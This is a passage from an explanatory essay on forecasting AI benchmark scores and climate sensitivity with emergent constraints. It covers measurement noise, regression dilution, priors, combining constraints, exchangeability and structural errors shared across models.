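| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was the worst predictor across all models, since developers continually release weak models. It worked better for the best models, probably because it reflects improvements in training methods as well as growth in compute. But few models are the best of their time, and some test periods lasted only two months, so small differences in the table mean little.

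To make their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo rating from release date, and then benchmark score from Elo rating. They chose this route because release dates and Elo ratings were public for nearly all leading models. For SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, they predicted a score of 54 per cent with a simple agent program that gives the model a few basic tools, and 87 per cent based on the best published results, which included those from programs built specially for the benchmark.

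The forecast for the best results was somewhat too high. Anthropic reported about 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The forecast for a simple agent was much too low. By then, the best models solved roughly three quarters of the tasks with the simple agent used on the benchmark's own leaderboard. That agent differed from the one in the forecast, but the difference is unlikely to account for a 20-point gap.

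Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make both forecasts too low. The result was probably mixed because reasoning models learned to plan and check their work, which the special programs had previously made models do. This would raise scores with a simple agent much more than it would raise the best scores. The forecasts also assumed that a perfect score was possible, but faulty tasks can keep even an excellent model below 100 per cent.

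Their forecasts for other benchmarks had very wide ranges. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, they expected models to match the human experts' baseline around December 2026, but the 95 per cent interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A forecast this wide is hard to prove wrong and of little use for planning.

### A forecast of general capability

Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend in their combined capability score. The best models' scores had risen by about 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, they would reach about 4.4 by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5.

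To test the method, Ho and colleagues repeated the forecast using only models released before September 2024, a cutoff they chose as a difficult case. The forecast slightly underestimated progress over the next year, when all the models that advanced the frontier were reasoning models. The small error is reassuring given the difficulty of the test.

The score of Claude Fable 5.2 is a rough check on the main forecast. The model scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the same measure. That converts to a capability between 3.5 and 3.7, depending on which of the two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used for the conversion. The forecast for November 2026 was about 3.3, so progress was roughly three to seven months ahead of it. The conversion is approximate because Epoch has since changed the index, and a single model may also be unusually good for its date.

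Ho and colleagues had already found signs that progress was speeding up. When they allowed the trend's slope to change once, the best fit placed the change in April 2024, with the rate rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This increase, by a factor of 1.95, fell just short of the factor of 2 they required to count as an acceleration. The evidence was also weak because the method falsely detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none.

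The newer data make the acceleration more plausible. If capability grew by 0.69 units a year from GPT-5 onwards, the best model in November 2026 would have a capability of about 3.5, which is closer to Claude Fable 5.2's than the original forecast was. The cause is less clear because the estimated start of the acceleration is several months before the first reasoning models. Either something else started it or the method's date is too early.

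### Predicting the missing scores

The forecasts above describe the best model at some future date. Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead use BenchPress to predict a particular model's missing benchmark scores. Their median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points when they predicted the benchmark's average score for every model.

They also adapted Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling law to the same table. The version that used the eight most widely reported benchmarks as predictors had a median error of 5.9 points. A version that first filled in the whole table had an error of 12.2 points, worse than predicting the average. Such a sparse table is a hard test for a method designed for nearly complete data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that the scaling law is better for predicting a stronger model from weaker ones alone.

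Using published scores can also make a prediction look better than it is. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had GPT-5.5 predict hidden benchmark scores from the scores of similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 points without them. Given the names, it could draw on information about the models from its training, possibly including the hidden scores themselves.

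### Reasoning models as a new generation

Reasoning models are the nearest AI equivalent of a new generation of climate models. Developers began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model's performance in mathematics or coding without adding pretraining compute. Predictions based on pretraining compute should therefore fail for those abilities, much as predictors based on tropical clouds failed to capture the changes over the Southern Ocean in CMIP6.

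Zhang and colleagues used models from one period to fit an upper boundary on scores at each level of pretraining compute, then checked it against models from the next period. Their four periods ran up to March 2025, and all but the first lasted three months. If a boundary still held, 98 per cent of the new models should have fallen on or below it. The actual share was within 2 percentage points of that for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MUSR, which tests reasoning over long stories. The boundary for difficult mathematics moved upwards, and the boundary for following instructions also did, but by less.

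The four stable results are limited evidence for the compute-based boundaries. Across all six benchmarks, the share was off by an average of 2.2 percentage points with these boundaries, compared with only 3.6 with a flat boundary that ignored compute. The tests also excluded new models that used more compute than any earlier model, so they provide no evidence on whether the boundaries hold for larger models.

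Zhang and colleagues ran a longer test that included reasoning models. They evaluated about 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were not on the original leaderboard, including the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families. The old boundaries still lay above the best new scores on most benchmarks, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics.

In a separate fit based on model size and release date, the best attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Reinforcement learning was probably not the only cause, because developers also train small models on far more text than they used to, which takes more compute. Training Llama-3-8B took nearly nine times as much compute as training Llama-2-7B.

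Such a change should weaken predictions based on benchmark scores less than those based on compute. If reinforcement learning makes a model better at mathematics in general, its scores on two mathematics benchmarks both rise, and the model moves along the line relating them. Past warming has the same advantage as a predictor of future warming.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 that November. BenchPress predicted each model's scores using only data from models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

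The last figure is too favourable because it includes each known score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores in the table, so with ten of them known, nearly half of its errors were automatically zero. The three models with more than 60 scores, which this affects least, had median errors of 4.2 to 5.7 points with ten known scores.

The results for individual models suggest the first reasoning models were harder to predict. The table covers releases up to mid-April 2025 but excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3, which could work with or without extended reasoning. Errors are in points, for predictions given five known scores.

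| Reasoning models | Error | Other models | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.2 | GPT-4.5 | 4.4 |
| o3-mini | 5.9 | Llama 4 Maverick | 4.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 5.0 | GPT-4.1 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 5.9 | GPT-4.1 mini | 4.6 |
| o4-mini | 6.1 | GPT-4.1 nano | 4.8 |

Every reasoning model had a larger error than every non-reasoning model, but the typical difference was only about one and a half points. The error was below 5 points for most of the reasoning models released from July 2025 onwards, perhaps because BenchPress had similar models to learn from by then. These groups are small, and each model had scores on a different set of benchmarks. Still, the old relationships seem to have become less accurate without breaking down, a milder failure than that of most of the climate constraints in CMIP6.

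Another of their tests comes closer to fitting a relationship in one generation and applying it to the next. They divided all 84 models into three equal groups by release date and predicted the newest group's scores from three known scores per model. BenchPress was significantly less accurate when it learned from the oldest group, released before late February 2025, than from the middle one (p = 0.002). The middle group contained many more reasoning models, but it probably also shared more benchmarks with the newest models, so the difference in accuracy could come from a change in the relationships, a lack of common data, or both.

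AI researchers can deal with either problem by adding recent models and refitting. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos did this in August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error on hidden scores was 4.4 points, slightly lower than in May.

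## Measurement noise and the width of the prediction

Half of BenchPress's predictions miss by more than its median error of 4.6 points, but the median alone is not enough to identify them. Anyone relying on a single prediction therefore needs an interval around it. The right width depends on several kinds of error, and more models or better measurements reduce only some of them.

### Where the errors come from

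The observed predictor is never exact. Satellite records cover only a few decades, the longer thermometer records have gaps, and both depend on imperfect instruments. Williamson and colleagues warn that two satellite products can share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove either is right. Schlund and colleagues followed the original studies in using only one combination of datasets for each constraint, so they expect their error bars to be too narrow.

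Each climate model's predictor value is also uncertain, because the model's random warm and cold years differ from run to run while its ECS stays the same.

The models also scatter about the line for reasons other than noise, such as feedbacks that the predictor does not measure. The true relationship may not be a straight line. Williamson and colleagues show with invented data that fitting a curve can narrow the estimate if the observation falls where the curve is shallow, though the same observation error would widen it where the curve is steep. With few models, the position of the line is also uncertain.

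These errors can differ greatly in size. For the constraint based on temperature variability, Williamson and Sansom estimated a slope of 12.06, with a standard deviation of 2.62, and a residual error of 0.59 K. The observed predictor had an error of 0.016 K, which the slope converts into 0.19 K of ECS. Combined in quadrature, the two errors come to 0.62 K, so even a perfect temperature record would hardly narrow the estimate. But some of the 0.59 K probably comes from random variability in the models' own predictors, which was large enough that the correlation changed greatly depending on which runs were used.

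### How noise flattens the slope

Random variability in the models' predictors also makes the fitted line too flat, because it spreads the dots sideways without moving them up or down. The models farthest to the right on the plot are there partly by chance. Their true predictors are closer to the average, so their ECS is less extreme than their position suggests.

With many models, and noise unrelated to anything else on the plot, the size of the effect is

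fitted slope = true slope × reliability

reliability = variance of the true predictor / (variance of the true predictor + variance of the noise)

In the invented example with twenty models, the predictor had a standard deviation of 0.3 and the fitted slope was 2. Suppose that noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 contributed to that spread. The noise then accounts for 0.0225 of the total variance of 0.09, so the reliability is 0.75 and the true slope is 2/0.75, or about 2.7. The noise also added to the scatter, and without it the residual error would be 0.36 K instead of 0.5 K.

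The simplest remedy is to average several runs of each model. Four runs would halve the noise, raising the reliability to 0.92 and the expected slope to about 2.5. Another is orthogonal distance regression, which allows for errors in both directions when fitting the line. Williamson and colleagues also describe a hierarchical method, which treats each model's true predictor X_m as unknown:

- Run j of model m: X_mj = X_m + random variability
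- Target of model m: Y_m = a + b·X_m + scatter

Differences between runs of the same model show how large the random variability is. The calculation then estimates the true predictors and the line together. It assumes that the variability is equally large in every model, which may not be true. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) shows that ignoring this variability can bias both the projection and its error bars.

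### When correcting the slope helps

A steeper line does not always give a better prediction. Suppose the Earth's measured predictor is 1.4, above the models' average of 1.0. If the Earth's record is as noisy as a model run, noise probably accounts for part of that difference, and the best guess for the true value is 1.3. The corrected slope then gives 3.2 + 2.67 × 0.3 = 4.0 K, the same as the uncorrected line gives at 1.4. Correcting the slope but using 1.4 as the true value would give 4.3 K, which is too high.

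The correction helps when the Earth's predictor is less noisy than the models'. The table gives the best slope to apply to a measurement of 1.4 if the Earth's true predictor comes from the same distribution as the models'. It does not include the uncertainty from having only twenty models.

| Noise in the Earth's predictor | Slope | Estimated ECS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | 4.3 K | 0.36 K |
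| 0.10 | 2.32 | 4.1 K | 0.44 K |
| 0.15 | 2.00 | 4.0 K | 0.50 K |

The flattened line, however, predicts values that are too low when extrapolated to language models much stronger than those in the fit, and AI researchers extrapolate more often than climate scientists do. These stronger models have high benchmark scores mainly because they are more capable, but the flattened line's slope is reduced as if luck explained part of their lead. In the example's units, a system with a true predictor of 2.0 would be at 5.9 on the corrected line but 5.2 on the flattened one.

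A correction can also make the estimate worse if the analyst misjudges the noise. Assuming a reliability of 0.5 instead of 0.75 would give a slope of 4. Orthogonal distance regression can overcorrect in the same way if the analyst ignores variation in ECS between models that the predictor doesn't explain.

### What to assume before the measurement

Schlund and colleagues' formula starts from the assumption that every value of the predictor is equally likely. Bowman, Cressie and colleagues (2018), in *A hierarchical statistical framework for emergent constraints*, start from the spread of the models instead. Their method links three quantities in a chain. The satellite measurement depends on the current climate, and the future climate also depends on the current climate, so the measurement provides information about the future only through the current climate. If all the distributions are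 bell curves, the result is

estimate = ȳ + b·G·(x₀ − x̄)

variance = σ_y² · (1 − r²·G)

where σ_y is the models' spread in the target and x₀ is the measurement. G is the variance of the predictor across the models, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the measurement error. It is close to 1 for a precise measurement and close to 0 for a poor one, in which case the estimate stays near the models' average.

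For the snow feedback in 25 CMIP5 models, r was 0.86. The satellite measurement's error was about a sixth of the models' spread, so G was 0.97. The standard deviation of the prediction fell from 0.32 to 0.17 per cent per degree, and a measurement without error would have reduced it only to 0.16. If the measurement error had been as large as the models' spread, the standard deviation would have fallen by only about a fifth.

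Under Bowman and colleagues' formula, even a poor measurement cannot make the prediction wider than the spread of the raw models. In the invented example, with a satellite error of 0.3, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.66 K, compared with 0.80 K under Schlund and colleagues' assumption and 0.78 K if the satellite is ignored. However, the formula treats the slope and the correlation as known exactly and has no term for random variability in the models' own predictors.

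It also relies on the models' spread being a sensible starting point. Renoult, Annan and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian framework for emergent constraints*, object that this makes it hard to reach an estimate outside the models' range, even if the observation is outside that range. They prefer to choose the prior, or starting assumption about ECS, separately from the models.

Their predictor is how much colder the tropics were at the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago. Geological evidence suggests 2.2 K, with a 90 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.9 K. The method has three steps:

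1. Fit a line that predicts tropical cooling from ECS, which reverses the usual direction.
2. Choose a prior for ECS.
3. For each possible ECS, use the line to calculate how probable the observed cooling would be, and multiply that by the prior.

Renoult and colleagues tried three priors. A uniform prior makes all values from 0 to 10 K equally likely. A gamma prior gives more weight to moderate values and has a similar 90 per cent range, 0.7 to 9.5 K. A Cauchy prior also gives more weight to moderate values but has a very long tail, with a 90 per cent range of 0.5 to 28.7 K. The table gives the resulting 90 per cent ranges for ECS, in kelvin, alongside those from two other methods.

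| Method | Seven older models | With seven newer models added |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchy prior | 1.0–4.5 | 0.7–4.8 |
| Gamma prior | 1.0–4.5 | 0.9–4.8 |
| Uniform prior | 0.8–5.0 | 0.6–5.4 |
| Ordinary regression | 1.0–4.5 | 1.4–4.6 |
| Bowman and colleagues' method | 1.8–4.1 | 2.2–4.2 |

The choice between the Cauchy and gamma priors made almost no difference, despite the Cauchy's long tail. The uniform prior raised the upper limit by about half a degree.

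The seven newer models show no correlation between cooling and ECS, so adding them weakened the relationship. In the second column, the ranges from Renoult and colleagues' method widened, as we would expect, but those from the other two methods narrowed. When the correlation is weak, the ordinary regression line is nearly flat, and the prediction depends mostly on the models' average ECS and their spread. That is reasonable only if the models' spread is a good guide to the Earth's ECS.

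Williamson and colleagues criticise the reversed regression because it produces a different line and, in their view, a biased estimate. In the invented example, the reversed line has a slope of 3.4 instead of 2. With a prior that treats every ECS as equally likely, a measurement of 1.4 then gives 4.6 K instead of 4.0 K. If the prior is instead the models' own spread, the reversed line also gives 4.0 K. The two sides therefore disagree about the prior, and the direction of the regression matters only because it determines which prior the analyst has to choose explicitly.

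### Combining several constraints

An explicit prior makes it easy to combine constraints, because the result of one can serve as the prior for the next. Renoult and colleagues did this with the ice age and a warm period about three million years ago. With the latest version of each model, the ice age gave an ECS of 0.7 to 5.2 K, the warm period gave 0.4 to 4.5 K, and the two together gave 0.8 to 4.0 K. Combining them this way assumes that their errors are unrelated, which is plausible because the geological evidence is different and ice sheets matter much more in the cold period. But a few models appear in both sets, and an error in one of them could affect both results.

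Constraints based on today's clouds overlap more. Williamson and colleagues describe two methods that Bretherton and Caldwell proposed in 2020 for combining them. Method C takes account of the correlations between predictors, much like a regression with several predictors at once. It can become unstable when the predictors are too similar. Method U assumes that the predictors are related only through their shared connection with the target. With perfect measurements, this assumption gives

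σ_y² / variance of the prediction = 1 + Σ r_i² / (1 − r_i²)

where r_i is the correlation of predictor i with the target. One predictor with a correlation of 0.7 cuts the standard deviation by 29 per cent, and four cut it by 55 per cent.

Those figures overstate the reduction in uncertainty if the correlations are exaggerated, as they probably are when researchers noticed the predictors because they correlated strongly. Bretherton and Caldwell therefore multiply each ratio of explained to unexplained variance, r²/(1 − r²), by a factor below one. With a factor of one half, the four predictors cut the standard deviation by 41 per cent instead of 55.

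The analyst has to choose the factor, and one half would sometimes be too high. R² for Brient and Schneider's low-cloud predictor fell from 0.38 in CMIP5 to 0.12 in CMIP6, which reduced the ratio of explained to unexplained variance to about 0.22 of its earlier value.

For a set of 11 published constraints, method C without this adjustment gave an ECS of 4.1 ± 0.8 K (two standard deviations). Method U with a large adjustment gave 4.0 ± 1.3 K. Only the wider range includes the IPCC's best estimate of 3 K. But the central estimate hardly changed, so the adjustment would do little to correct an error that pushed most of the constraints in the same direction.

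### Noise in benchmark scores

A benchmark score is a noisy predictor too, because a different sample of questions would give a slightly different score. If a model has probability p of answering each of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). On the logit scale, the error is approximately 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). For 200 questions, the errors are:

| Correct answers | Error in percentage points | Error on the logit scale |
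|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 0.71 |

As scores approach the ceiling, their standard errors in percentage points shrink, but the differences between models shrink faster, so the models are harder to tell apart. Scores of 50 and 63 per cent are as far apart on the logit scale as 95 and 97. If two models answer separate sets of 200 questions, the gap between 50 and 63 is 2.6 times its standard error, while the gap between 95 and 97 is about equal to its standard error. Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise.

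This flattens the fitted slope more as a benchmark becomes too easy. Suppose the models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logit scale, including noise. The reliability is 0.92 for models scoring around 50 per cent but only 0.58 for those around 95 per cent. A line fitted to the stronger group would have little more than half the true slope. A perfect score has an infinite logit, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos move such scores slightly below 100 per cent before BenchPress uses them.

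Short benchmarks are especially noisy. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year, so the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 9 percentage points. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the cheap benchmarks that best predicted all the others, the search selected two editions of AIME. They interpret the second edition as a way to average out noise, since it measures much the same ability as the first.

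Adding questions to a test does not remove every kind of error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that repeating a test with identical prompts can change a score by 1 to 3 points. Using different software to ask the questions and mark the answers can change it by more than 5 points. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, shifted scores considerably.

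Measurement errors can also make predictions look better than they are. The flattening formula assumes that noise in the predictor is unrelated to noise in the target. A developer that runs every test with unusually favourable settings raises both scores, which strengthens the correlation between them even if the tests measure no shared capability.

Mistakes in the answer key bend the relationship. Suppose 6.5 per cent of the answers are wrong, as in MMLU, and models get no credit for answering those questions correctly. A model that improves from 95 to 99 per cent on a perfect key would improve only from 88.8 to 92.6 per cent on this one. On the logit scale, the measured improvement is about a quarter of the real one. Testing more models would not help, because the same mistakes affect them all.

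Missing scores create another problem. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, popular models mostly have scores on popular benchmarks, so the gaps are far from random. Researchers can test BenchPress only on published scores, and its accuracy on those may not carry over to a benchmark that few developers have run. Its predictions for a benchmark became significantly worse when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed three quarters of that benchmark's training scores, or when they removed the benchmarks most strongly correlated with it.

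### Intervals for capability predictions

Ruan and colleagues' registered formulas give a single score for each model, with no term for noise in the benchmarks. Some other AI forecasts include intervals. For example, the interval in Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for AI research engineering covered nearly eight years.

BenchPress gives an interval for every score it predicts. Zeng and Papailiopoulos first estimate how risky each prediction is, based on how much the predictions from several methods differ and how much relevant data the table contains, such as the number of known scores for the model and the benchmark. They train this risk estimate on some hidden scores and test it on others.

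Predictions with a lower estimated risk tended to be more accurate. The median error was 1.8 points for the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated risk, 3.1 points for the three fifths with the lowest risk, and 4.6 points overall. A developer could accept the low-risk predictions and run the benchmarks for the rest.

Conformal calibration then turns the risk into a 90 per cent interval, using the errors on known scores to set the interval's width. It does not require the errors to follow a bell curve. But it achieves 90 per cent coverage only on average, and only if the new scores resemble those used for calibration. The intervals could cover 95 per cent of scores for familiar models and far fewer for an unusual one. A new kind of model, or a benchmark with unusual gaps in its data, could make the intervals too narrow.

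Some decisions depend only on which of two models is better. BenchPress put 84 per cent of pairs in the right order on a typical benchmark, and 92 per cent when the true scores differed by at least five points, so many of its mistakes involved models that were nearly tied.

An interval for a trend is narrower than an interval for a single model. The 95 per cent interval that Ho and colleagues gave for the rate of progress at the frontier implies a capability of about 3.2 to 3.5 by November 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 was at or just above the top of that range. This is only weak evidence that the interval was too narrow, because the interval covers uncertainty in the average rate of progress and leaves out how far a single model might be from the trend.

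Judging whether intervals have the right width takes many predictions. Even if 90 per cent intervals have exactly the right width, they will miss at least four of 20 independent outcomes about 13 per cent of the time. Twenty new language models from a few families would provide less evidence than 20 independent outcomes.

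## Whether the target belongs with the models that were compared

Prediction intervals can also be too narrow because the formulas for an emergent constraint assume that the real climate lies about as far from the models' line as another climate model would. In the invented example, the twenty models scatter around the line with a residual error of 0.5 K, so the calculation uses 0.5 K for the Earth too. But the Earth is not a climate model. It could lie farther from the line than any of them, and testing more models would not reveal whether it does.

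### What exchangeability means

Unknown quantities are exchangeable for a person if shuffling their labels would not change any of the probabilities that the person assigns to them. Suppose someone knows that twenty climate models exist but nothing about how they differ. That person has no reason to expect a higher ECS from model 3 than from model 17, so the twenty values are exchangeable. They need not be independent, since learning that the first nineteen values were high would be a good reason to expect a high twentieth.

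An emergent constraint needs only conditional exchangeability. According to Williamson and Sansom, if several models have the same value of the predictor, nothing else known about them should change what one expects of their ECS. Astfalck, Williamson and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Coexchangeable process modelling for uncertainty quantification in joint climate reconstruction*, which combines climate models with geological evidence to reconstruct sea temperature and sea ice at the height of the last ice age. They could not treat the models' ice cover as exchangeable, because a model with warmer water supports less ice, but they could for models with the same water temperature.

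The standard calculation then adds the Earth to the set, with its ECS assumed to be exchangeable with the models' values, given its predictor. According to Williamson and Sansom, this amounts to believing that no process is systematically missing from the models that would make the real world behave differently. Anyone who can name such a process should conclude that the usual error bars are too narrow.

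Textbook regression goes further and assumes that the models and the Earth are independent random draws from one distribution. But climate models are deterministic programs, so only their starting conditions could make their results random, and our Earth was not drawn from a population of Earths.

### Three views of where the Earth lies

Many climate scientists have instead treated each model as the true climate plus an error of its own, so that averaging the models cancels the errors. Christiansen (2020), in *Understanding the distribution of multi-model ensembles*, points out that the average's error shrinks to zero as models are added only if the models are centred on the truth. If the Earth is exchangeable with the models, it will typically be as far from their average as any one model is.

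*On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* finds neither view satisfactory, because both leave out errors that all the models share. Modelling groups have the same incomplete knowledge of the climate, similar numerical methods and limited computing time, so some of their mistakes will be the same.

Rougier, Goldstein and House (2013), in *Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles*, proposed a weaker assumption. The models are exchangeable with one another, and the Earth is related to all of them in the same way, but it isn't a further model. Their earlier presentation, *A new statistical framework for analysing multi-model ensembles* (2010), sets this out in two equations:

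- Model j: X_j = M + R_j
- Earth: Y = M + U

M is a "representative" model containing what the models have in common. R_j is model j's departure from M, and U, called the discrepancy, is the Earth's departure from M. The method is "second-order" because it requires only means, variances and covariances, not complete probability distributions.

The other two views are special cases. If U is zero, the models scatter around the truth. If U has the same variance as the R_j, the Earth behaves like one more model, at least as far as means and variances go. The variance of the difference between the Earth and the average of m models is

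Var(U) + Var(R)/m

Adding models reduces only the second term. The table applies this to the twenty invented models, whose ECS values have a standard deviation of 0.78 K. In the last row, the Earth has the same scatter as a model, and all the models also share an independent error of 0.4 K.

| Assumption about the Earth | Typical error of the average of 20 models | With unlimited models |
|---|---|---|
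| The models are centred on it | 0.17 K | 0 |
| It is like one more model | 0.80 K | 0.78 K |
| It also departs from all the models by 0.4 K | 0.89 K | 0.88 K |

Agreement between models can be misleading because each model's error, Y − X_j, contains the same discrepancy, U. If U is large, it makes all the models wrong in the same direction, and comparing them with one another cannot reveal it. Rougier and colleagues tested their method by predicting each model from the others, which checks the assumptions about the models. For the Earth's discrepancy, they relied on judgements of how good the models are.

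### Adding a discrepancy to a constraint

A regression's prediction already allows for the Earth to scatter around the fitted line as much as an ordinary model does, so the added discrepancy should cover only the scatter beyond that. In the invented example, the central estimate was 3.4 K and the prediction variance was 0.304 K². A discrepancy with a standard deviation of 0.4 K adds 0.16 K², raising the variance to 0.464 K². The standard deviation rises from 0.55 to 0.68 K, and the two-in-three range widens from 2.9–3.9 K to 2.7–4.1 K.

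The unconstrained estimate needs the same allowance, since the raw models share the same errors. Its standard deviation rises from 0.78 to 0.88 K. The constraint is still useful, but it now reduces the uncertainty by 22 per cent instead of 30.

A figure of 0.4 K is plausible. The average estimate from the 11 constraints that Schlund and colleagues tested changed by about that much between CMIP5 and CMIP6, although the observations were the same. Estimates from individual constraints changed by more, and an error common to both generations of models would not show up in these changes.

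Williamson and Sansom's method is more elaborate because processes missing from the models could change the slope of the relationship as well as the Earth's distance from the line. They give the Earth its own slope, intercept and residual scatter, all with extra uncertainty, and centre the slope and intercept on the models' values. The Earth would be a single dot on the plot, so its slope needs an interpretation. They suggest thinking of it as the slope the relationship would eventually have if modellers kept improving all their models, generation after generation. A scientist can then judge the extra uncertainty by considering how much the slope might change from one generation to the next.

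To turn that judgement into numbers, they ask how confident a scientist is that the physical explanation carries over to the real world, using the IPCC's vocabulary. "Virtually certain" means 99 per cent, "very likely" 90 and "likely" 66. For the constraint based on temperature variability, whose slope is 12.06 with a standard deviation of 2.62, the steps are:

1. Suppose the scientist considers it "likely" that the relationship holds. This leaves 34 per cent, half of which goes to the possibility that the Earth's slope has the opposite sign.
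2. Widen the bell curve for the slope until 17 per cent of it lies below zero. Its standard deviation has to be 12.6, so the extra uncertainty is √(12.6² − 2.62²), or about 12.4. For "virtually certain", it would be only 3.9.
3. Widen the intercept to match. If the slope were zero, the predictor would provide no information, so the line should then be flat at the current best guess for ECS, which they take to be 3 K.
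4. Widen the residual scatter until there is a 17 per cent chance that it exceeds the existing uncertainty in ECS, for which they use a standard deviation of 1.5 K.

The table gives the resulting two-in-three ranges for ECS, in kelvin, for five constraints fitted to CMIP5 models.

| Predictor | No discrepancy | "Very likely" | "Likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature variability | 2.20–3.38 | 2.09–3.53 | 1.81–3.79 |
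| Low-cloud reflection | 3.10–4.31 | 2.90–4.55 | 2.52–4.88 |
| Sum of two measures of air mixing | 3.59–5.02 | 3.19–5.48 | 2.61–6.04 |
| Extra belt of tropical rain | 2.66–4.14 | 2.56–4.25 | 2.27–4.54 |
| Seasonal change in low cloud | 2.52–4.33 | 2.53–4.30 | 2.48–4.35 |

A 17 per cent chance that the slope has the wrong sign widens the range for temperature variability by only about two thirds, partly because the method makes errors in the slope and the intercept nearly cancel for an observation near the middle of the models. The tails change more. Cox and colleagues gave less than a 1 per cent chance that ECS exceeds 4.5 K, but with "likely" confidence there is about a 5 per cent chance that it exceeds 4.75 K.

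Without a discrepancy, the ranges from the temperature variability and air mixing constraints do not overlap. With "likely" confidence, they overlap by more than 1 K and no longer appear to conflict. Williamson and Sansom still warn against merging such ranges into one supposedly objective estimate, because each depends on a different judgement about what makes the Earth exchangeable with the models.

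The range for seasonal low cloud hardly changes, probably because its slope across the models was already so uncertain that a modest level of confidence required little or no extra uncertainty. This is a weakness of the method, because an error shared by all the models could move the Earth away from a weak relationship as easily as from a strong one. The stated confidence also never changes the central estimate, even if a scientist knows of a missing process that would raise ECS.

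### One layer of ocean or two

Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021), in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, argue that a strong relationship may warrant a larger discrepancy than a weak one, because models that share an oversimplified structure can produce very strong relationships.

Their argument comes partly from experiments in which researchers run one climate model many times with different parameter values. The predictor and ECS then both depend on the same few parameters, so correlations between them are easy to find. In 2005, researchers found statistically robust predictors of ECS in a large set of such runs, but the relationships were inaccurate for CMIP models, which use different equations. If the CMIP models all used the same formula for some process and differed only in its constants, they too would amount to one model with varied parameters,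 and researchers would have no larger collection of models with which to detect the problem.

To demonstrate this, Sanderson and colleagues used two very simple climates. One is the single box of heat behind the temperature variability constraint:

C · dT/dt = F − λT

The other adds a deep ocean, with temperature T₀ and heat capacity C₀:

C · dT/dt = F − λT − εγ(T − T₀)

C₀ · dT₀/dt = γ(T − T₀)

As before, λ is the extra heat lost to space per degree of warming, and γ governs the flow of heat into the deep ocean. ε adjusts how strongly that flow affects the surface. The researchers made 50 versions of each climate with different parameter values and applied the same forcing to all of them. The forcing rose steadily for 140 years, to roughly the level of quadrupled carbon dioxide, then stayed constant for another 140, with random variations throughout. They then checked how well three predictors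 worked in each set of 50.

| Predictor | Target | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming by year 70 | Warming by year 140 | Strong | Strong |
| Warming by year 70 | Warming by year 280 | Strong | Much weaker |
| λ | Warming by year 140 or 280 | Nearly perfect | Weak |
| Temperature variability | Warming by year 140 | Strong | Weaker |
| Temperature variability | Warming by year 280 | Strong | Little or none |

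A one-layer climate adjusts to its forcing within a decade or two, so λ controls nearly all of its response. With two layers, the surface warms more slowly while the deep ocean takes up heat, and the rest of the warming takes centuries. Early warming depends on both λ and the deep ocean, and no single measurement can separate their effects.

A rough calculation shows how large the error can be. While the deep ocean is still cold, the surface warms by about F/(λ + γ) if ε is 1. If one planet has λ = 1.3 and γ = 0.5, and another has 0.9 for both, each has warmed by about 1.9 K at a forcing of 3.5 watts per square metre. If the forcing then doubles to 7 and stays there, the first planet eventually warms by 5.4 K and the second by 7.8 K. A one-layer model tuned to the same early warming needs λ = 1.8 and predicts only 3.9 K. Someone with fifty one-layer models would find an excellent correlation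 between early and eventual warming and give a narrow range around 3.9 K, too low for both planets.

The demonstration is not evidence that any particular published constraint fails. Real climate models have deep oceans, and how much the correlations weaken depends on the parameter ranges Sanderson and colleagues chose. Warming at year 280 is also not equilibrium warming. In both of their climates λ determines the final warming, so a good estimate of λ would still constrain ECS.

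Many CMIP models use similar formulas for how quickly warmer soil releases carbon. In CMIP5, a simple function of soil temperature and plant growth accounts for most of the models' soil carbon, but it does not reproduce the amounts observed in soils. A very strong relationship across models between year-to-year changes in carbon dioxide and the long-term loss of tropical carbon may therefore partly reflect a shared formula that does not hold for the Earth.

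Sanderson and colleagues are less worried about constraints that use a past trend to predict its continuation. A process missing from the models matters less if it affects past and future alike. It makes the prediction less reliable when it becomes important only later, as a shortage of nitrogen for plants might in a world with more carbon dioxide.

### Common physics as a reason for confidence

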